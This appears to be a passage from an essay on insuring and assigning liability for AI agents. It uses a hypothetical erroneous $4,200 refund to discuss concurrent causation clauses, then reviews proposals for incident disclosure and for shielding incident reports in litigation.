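Suppose the adjuster does this with the refund and finds that the bare model also writes $4,200 about once in 200 attempts. The insurer says the model caused the loss, so the exclusion applies. The company says its own failure to set a cap caused the loss, so the policy covers it. Both causes pass the but-for test, and more reruns would not settle the dispute. Insurers have had the same problem when wind and flood both damage a house, and some policies state in advance what happens when a covered cause and an excluded cause combine. An AI policy would need a similar clause.

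Trout and colleagues also warn that fear of liability stops organisations from learning. They report evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. They suggest measures including mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation, and changes to the rules on what litigants can demand in court. Shielding incident reports from litigants would probably make the reports franker, but it would also keep useful evidence from people the agents had harmed. A legislature that adopted this protection would need to give those people another way to get the facts, as American law does by letting litigants use the NTSB's factual reports.
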